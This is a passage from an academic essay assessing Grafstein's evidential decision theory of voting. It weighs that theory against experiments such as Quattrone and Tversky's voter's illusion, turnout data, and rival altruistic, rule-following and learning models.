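Fullhart accepts an even odder result, that an undecided citizen who has always backed the loser should, on evidential grounds, vote for the worse candidate. He replies that such voters must be rare, because most people cannot choose contrary to most other people. That makes the problem smaller, but the advice is just as strange. Grafstein avoids Neal's case by assuming that the people who share a voter's preferences are also the people who respond to the same influences. Where that is false, his argument can imply that a citizen should not vote.

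Logical decision theory gives voters a reason to vote that does not depend on what their decision indicates about other people's turnout. As Yudkowsky describes it in *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, people who reason alike should choose as if they were determining the result of their shared reasoning, and so deciding for the whole cohort. In his example one candidate wins a regional election by 50,833 votes to 50,220, so a cohort of 614 abstainers could have reversed the result. Each member should weigh the consequences of all 614 voting against the costs to all 614, whereas an evidential voter weighs only their own cost against what their decision indicates about others. It is unclear who belongs to the cohort, since no two people reason in exactly the same way and hardly any voters have heard of the theory. Yudkowsky expects the evidential case for voting to be much weaker, because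 voters already know how often people like them turned out in the past, which is like looking into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing. But past turnout shows only how often such people usually vote, so a voter's decision can still be evidence of whether something has mobilised them this year.

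## Whether the theory explains why people vote

Grafstein could be right about why citizens vote even if causal decision theorists are right about whether they should, because people often act on faulty reasoning. His theory describes their behaviour correctly only if citizens treat their own vote as a sign of what like-minded citizens will do, and some of them vote because of it. Surveys offer little direct support for this. According to Dowding, people say that they vote to express a preference, to improve their candidate's chances, or because they feel they ought to. None of these reasons obviously involves treating one's vote as a welcome sign of other people's turnout. But the theory doesn't require voters to describe their reasons this way, and someone who talks of improving a candidate's chances may be thinking partly of what similar people will do. Better evidence has to come from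 experiments and patterns of turnout.

### The voter's illusion

The most relevant experiment predates Grafstein's article. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky (1984) investigated diagnostic reasoning, in which people treat their own act as a sign of something it does not cause. They began with a case unrelated to politics. Thirty-eight undergraduates put a forearm into cold circulating water, exercised, and then put the arm in again. Some had been told that people who tolerate cold better after exercise tend to live longer, and others had been told the reverse. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went with a longer life.

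In the cover story, as Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky* describes it, people have one of two types of heart, and keeping an arm in cold water reveals which type they have but does not lengthen their lives. The students' behavior is a problem for Grafstein's remark that nobody simply wills a change of type. They could not change their hearts, but they did produce the symptom of the better type, apparently without admitting it to themselves.

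In the second experiment 315 undergraduates considered an imaginary election. Each was to imagine supporting Party A in a country where Party A and its rival had 4 million supporters each and another 4 million voters were independents. The students then read one of two theories about what would decide the result:

- Supporters of the two parties will turn out at equal rates, so the independents will decide the election.
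- The independents will divide evenly, so the party that gets more of its own supporters to the polls will win.

More students said they would vote if they had read the second theory.

A single ballot has the same causal effect under both theories because it is one vote among millions. The cost of voting and the value of victory are also the same. The theories differ in what a supporter's own decision indicates about the election's outcome. Under the first theory, a student who votes may take this as a sign that other supporters of Party A will vote, but the rival's supporters will then turn out at the same rate and cancel the advantage. The evidential gain is no larger than p. Under the second theory, nothing cancels the advantage, and each extra percentage point of turnout among Party A's supporters gives the party 40,000 more votes. The students' answers changed as conditional expected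 utility predicts, even though pB was the same under both theories.

The result supports Grafstein less than it first appears to because, according to Wikisum, students who read the second theory were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. If they believed this literally, they were reasoning causally from a false belief, and voting would also be rational under causal decision theory for someone with that belief. Quattrone and Tversky called the phenomenon an illusion, whereas Grafstein's voter has no false beliefs about what a vote causes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling students that all the other supporters have already voted by secret postal ballot. This should weaken any belief that they can influence the others, but a student's vote would provide the same evidence as before.

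Other readings are also possible. Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger, who studied the decision to vote in 2004, distinguished the voter's illusion from a belief in personal relevance, the feeling that one's own vote matters whatever others do. A student who reads that party supporters will decide the election may simply feel more important. Or the student may feel a stronger obligation to vote, because the party needs its supporters under the second theory but not under the first.

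Finally, saying that one would vote in an imaginary country takes no effort. Wikisum's anonymous author found the cold-water study more persuasive for this reason. I think that is right, although the study had only 38 participants and doesn't show that people who will put up with some discomfort for a good sign about themselves would also do so for a good sign about several million strangers.

### Seeing one's own choice in other people

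The illusion requires people to project their own choices onto others, and there is plenty of evidence that they do, a tendency psychologists call the false consensus effect. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) reports it in the US presidential election of 2008 and in several statewide elections in 2010. Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 per cent in their estimates of each candidate's chance of winning.

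That large difference is between people who support different candidates, whereas the evidential gain in Grafstein's theory is the difference between one person's estimate of the chance of victory if they vote and their estimate if they abstain. A Democrat who thinks victory is 75 per cent likely either way has no evidential reason to vote. Wishful thinking could also explain the pattern without any projection.

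Two field studies in *If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us* bear more directly on turnout. In the first, voters estimated that their party would get a larger share of the vote in a coming election if nonvoters also voted. In the second, participants overestimated their party's support even after seeing poll-based forecasts, and those more committed to voting for a party overestimated by more.

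People who think that nonvoters lean their way can use the evidential argument for voting without assuming, as Grafstein does, that whatever brings out their own side keeps opponents at home. For them, any sign of higher overall turnout would be good news, and their own decision to vote is such a sign. A forecast should weaken the evidence that well-informed citizens get from their own votes. But if people still wrongly project their preferences onto nonvoters after seeing the forecast, the theory may work better as a description of their behavior than as advice on whether to vote.

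It is still unclear whether projection influences the decision to vote or results from it. Someone who has decided to vote for a party may then come to believe that everyone sensible agrees, in which case the belief does not explain the decision. A correlation between them cannot rule this out. Quattrone and Tversky's experiment provides better evidence on this point because they varied what a vote would indicate and then measured willingness to vote.

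A later experiment bears on a more distinctive prediction. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Eldar Shafir studied prisoner's dilemmas in which only some players knew what the other player had done. Many people competed when they knew the other's choice, whether it was to compete or to cooperate, yet cooperated when they did not know it. An evidential decision theorist would play this way, since one's own choice is evidence about the other player's only while that choice is unknown. A simple sense of duty does not easily explain the pattern, because duty should be strongest towards someone who is known to have cooperated. Shafir and Tversky did not regard the pattern as rational. They discussed it as a failure to think through each possibility in turn, and as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome while knowing, if pressed, that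 they cannot. A two-person game is also not much like an election, in which a player has millions of partners and never learns what most of them did.

### Closeness, cost and the size of the electorate

Dowding reports from Blais's survey that turnout in real elections rose with closeness in 28 of 33 studies. The five exceptions were two of the four cross-national studies and three of the 14 comparisons within the United States. The overall pattern supports Grafstein's theory, but it supports explanations based on pB equally well.

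Two large field experiments in the United States changed voters' beliefs about how close a race was, to separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of heavier campaigning in close races. One covered more than 16,000 people in 13 states during the 2010 elections for governor. Neither found evidence that believing a race is close makes people more likely to vote. This is evidence against the causal and evidential calculations about equally, since a voter who follows either should care about closeness.

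Electorate size better distinguishes Grafstein's theory from one built on p, because p shrinks as the electorate grows and the evidential gain need not. Dowding cites 13 studies of electorate size and turnout from Blais, of which seven found higher turnout in smaller electorates and six did not. Turnout is also higher in national elections than in local ones, although national electorates are far larger. This evidence fits Grafstein's theory better than one built on p. However, it fits a theory of duty equally well, and the higher national turnout could simply reflect a larger B.

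The evidential theory is better than the causal theory at explaining why small costs affect turnout. In the worked example, the causal calculation justifies voting only at a cost below 0.0001. Hardly anyone would be near that threshold, and a slightly longer journey to the polling station would make no difference because almost everybody would already be staying at home. The evidential threshold is about 40, where ordinary inconveniences can affect whether people vote. Dowding cites research in which turnout is higher with automatic registration and weekend voting, and lower among people who live further from a polling station.

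But some people respond to closeness and cost much more than others. Brian Barry recalculated Riker and Ordeshook's data and found that closeness had its greatest effect on people who felt less moral obligation to vote. The study of rain mentioned earlier found the same kind of difference. The evidential condition does not explain why dutiful citizens are less sensitive to closeness and cost. One could add a duty term, but duty would then explain why most voters turn out, and the evidential gain would at best explain why the rest do.

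Turnout in lopsided contests is harder to explain. In 1997 the Labour Party won the British constituency of Easington by 30,012 votes, and Dowding asks what useful effect each of those voters could have thought their ballot had. The evidential theory has a partial answer if supporters care about the size of a majority as well as about victory. With the turnout figures of the worked example, a member who votes should expect group turnout to be about one percentage point higher than if they had abstained. For a party with 40,000 supporters in a constituency, that is 400 votes, which is more noticeable than a single vote. It is unclear whether anyone in Easington cared about a difference of that size.

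### Can anyone measure how alike voters are?

These comparisons depend on an evidential gain that nobody has observed. Suppose that B is 1000 for everyone and that the cost of voting is spread evenly across citizens from 0 to 100. The theory then fits a turnout of 40 per cent if the evidential gain is 0.04, 60 per cent if it is 0.06, and 80 per cent if it is 0.08. A theorist who can choose the gain after seeing the turnout can explain any result, as Geys complained about the duty term. Grafstein's proof that his premises are consistent with observed turnout therefore supports the theory less than it seems to, unless the similarity of group members is determined from something other than turnout in the election he wants to explain.

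Something else could fix it, at least in principle. Let t be the turnout that a member expects from the group, and s the standard deviation of that turnout, a measure of how far the actual figure might differ from t. For a typical member, ordinary probability theory implies that voting instead of abstaining raises the expected turnout of the group by

s² / [t(1 − t)]

In the worked example, t is 0.55 and s is 0.05, which gives the one percentage point used above. A researcher could estimate s from earlier elections, for example by comparing the turnout of union members or regular churchgoers with what an informed person would have predicted at the time. Because s is squared, the result is sensitive to its value. If s is two percentage points instead of five, expected turnout rises by only 0.16 of a point. If each point of turnout adds four points to the chance of winning, as in the example,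 the evidential gain is about 0.0065, and the cost above which citizens stay at home drops from about 40 to 6.5.

The same records would show whether the turnout of opposing groups rises and falls together. If it does, much of the gain disappears. This would establish only what a vote really indicates, whereas a theory of behaviour depends on what citizens think it indicates. The obvious way to find out is to ask people before an election how likely their side is to win if they vote and how likely if they don't, and then to check the public record of who voted. Answers to vaguer questions are hard to interpret. Dowding cites surveys by Blais in which people greatly overestimate the chance that their vote will be decisive. According to Wikisum, Quattrone and Tversky argued in 1988 that the voter's illusion produces this kind of overestimate, because people assume that if they stay at home,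 others like them will too. A respondent who gives an absurdly high figure for that chance might be reporting something closer to an evidential gain.

### Altruists and rule-followers

If B includes benefits to other people, voting can be worthwhile without any diagnostic reasoning. Suppose a citizen thinks the better candidate would be worth $10 to each of 300 million Americans, or $3 billion in total. For the average American voter in 2008, p was 1 in 60 million, which makes pB $50. A citizen who gives strangers a tenth of the weight they give themselves would still value pB at about $5. The size of the electorate makes little difference, because a larger population lowers p but raises B.

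Dowding rejects this solution because he thinks p is too small for any plausible benefit to offset. But his most extreme figure comes from the coin-toss model, and a note to the same article mentions forecasting models that put p as high as 1 in 1.5 million in some swing states. With forecast-based figures, the altruistic explanation works quite well for anyone who cares even moderately about other people.

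Evren (2012), in *Altruism and Voting*, presents a game-theoretic model that predicts substantial turnout however large the electorate. The model depends on some citizens being altruistic and on nobody knowing exactly what fraction of each candidate's supporters they make up. This uncertainty stops p from collapsing as it does in the coin-toss model, because the two sides' totals could be close over a wide range of possible fractions. Grafstein's theory also depends on uncertainty about allies' turnout, but there it matters because it allows a citizen's own vote to be evidence of how many allies will vote.

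Other models do not rely on decisive votes. In Feddersen and Sandroni's *The Calculus of Ethical Voting* (2005), voting is costly and no vote is ever pivotal. Ethical citizens vote when they conclude that people of their type are morally obliged to. This obligation depends on the circumstances of the election, whereas Riker and Ordeshook treated it as a fixed taste. One can think of it as a rule to vote if one's cost is below a certain level, where the right level depends on what would happen if everyone of that type followed the rule. Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin proposed a similar model, in which citizens follow the rule that is best for their own group.

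This is probably the rival closest to Grafstein's theory, because both have citizens think about what people like them will do. But a rule-follower, like a member of Yudkowsky's cohort, counts the costs to the whole group. Quattrone and Tversky's experiment does not distinguish between the two, because a rule-follower should also be keener to vote under the theory that the independents divide evenly. In that case a rule telling Party A's supporters to vote could win the election, whereas it achieves nothing if the rival's supporters always match them.

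Learning exactly how many allies were going to vote would remove a citizen's evidential reason to vote but not a rule-follower's obligation, so it would distinguish the two motives. The closest test is Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which people cooperated less when they knew the other player's choice. In elections, however, the evidence that duty matters supports the rule-following explanation. Safe states could help distinguish evidential voters from altruists who reason causally, since those altruists have little reason to vote there.

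### Diagnostic behaviour without rationality

Dowding accepts that people may act diagnostically, as Grafstein maintains, but denies that this makes them rational. He draws on a 2003 model by Jonathan Bendor and colleagues in which citizens learn by trial and error. Each citizen has an aspiration level and becomes more likely to repeat an act if the result exceeds it. Citizens become more likely to vote if they voted and their side won, or if they abstained and it lost. Otherwise they become less likely to vote. In simulations, turnout settled at about 50 per cent even in large electorates.

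Hardly any of these citizens affect the result, so they learn to repeat acts that happened to coincide with success. Dowding calls this diagnostic behaviour. He doubts that the model describes real voters, since it implies that people who abstain and lose will almost always vote next time, while people who vote and lose will almost never vote again. But he thinks that both the model and Grafstein's theory may point towards unthinking rules that evolution has favoured. He writes that people may act diagnostically "because it gives competitive advantage to such populations."

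Dowding offers no direct evidence for this conjecture. A population whose members cooperate may do better than one whose members don't, but a free-rider within it does better still, so the advantage to the population does not by itself explain why the habit survives. An easier explanation might be that people in small groups could see and copy one another, so setting an example really did influence others, and the habit persisted where it no longer works. Diagnostic voting would then be misapplied causal reasoning, which is closer to Quattrone and Tversky's view than to Grafstein's.

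Grafstein did not want to rescue his theory by conceding that voters are irrational. The definition of rationality he defended in 1999 was meant to restore the consequences of a person's act to rational choice theory. A causal theorist will object to the word "consequences", since one person's vote does not cause other people's votes. The explanatory successes he claimed in 2002 would not show that voters who reason evidentially are rational either, because an accurate account of a common mistake also predicts well. Dowding wonders why anyone should want to defend voting as rational, and remarks that even the fiercest critics of rational choice theory are reluctant to call voting irrational.

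The disagreement has at least one observable consequence. If diagnostic voting rests on an illusion, people should do less of it once someone explains that their vote has no influence on others. If Grafstein is right, the explanation should make no difference, because the voters in his theory already know this. Dowding cites research suggesting that people can learn to free-ride in collective action problems, which supports the view that diagnostic voting is an illusion. This evidence is not decisive, because teaching people that voting is futile may also weaken their sense of duty or persuade them that they are no longer typical of their group.
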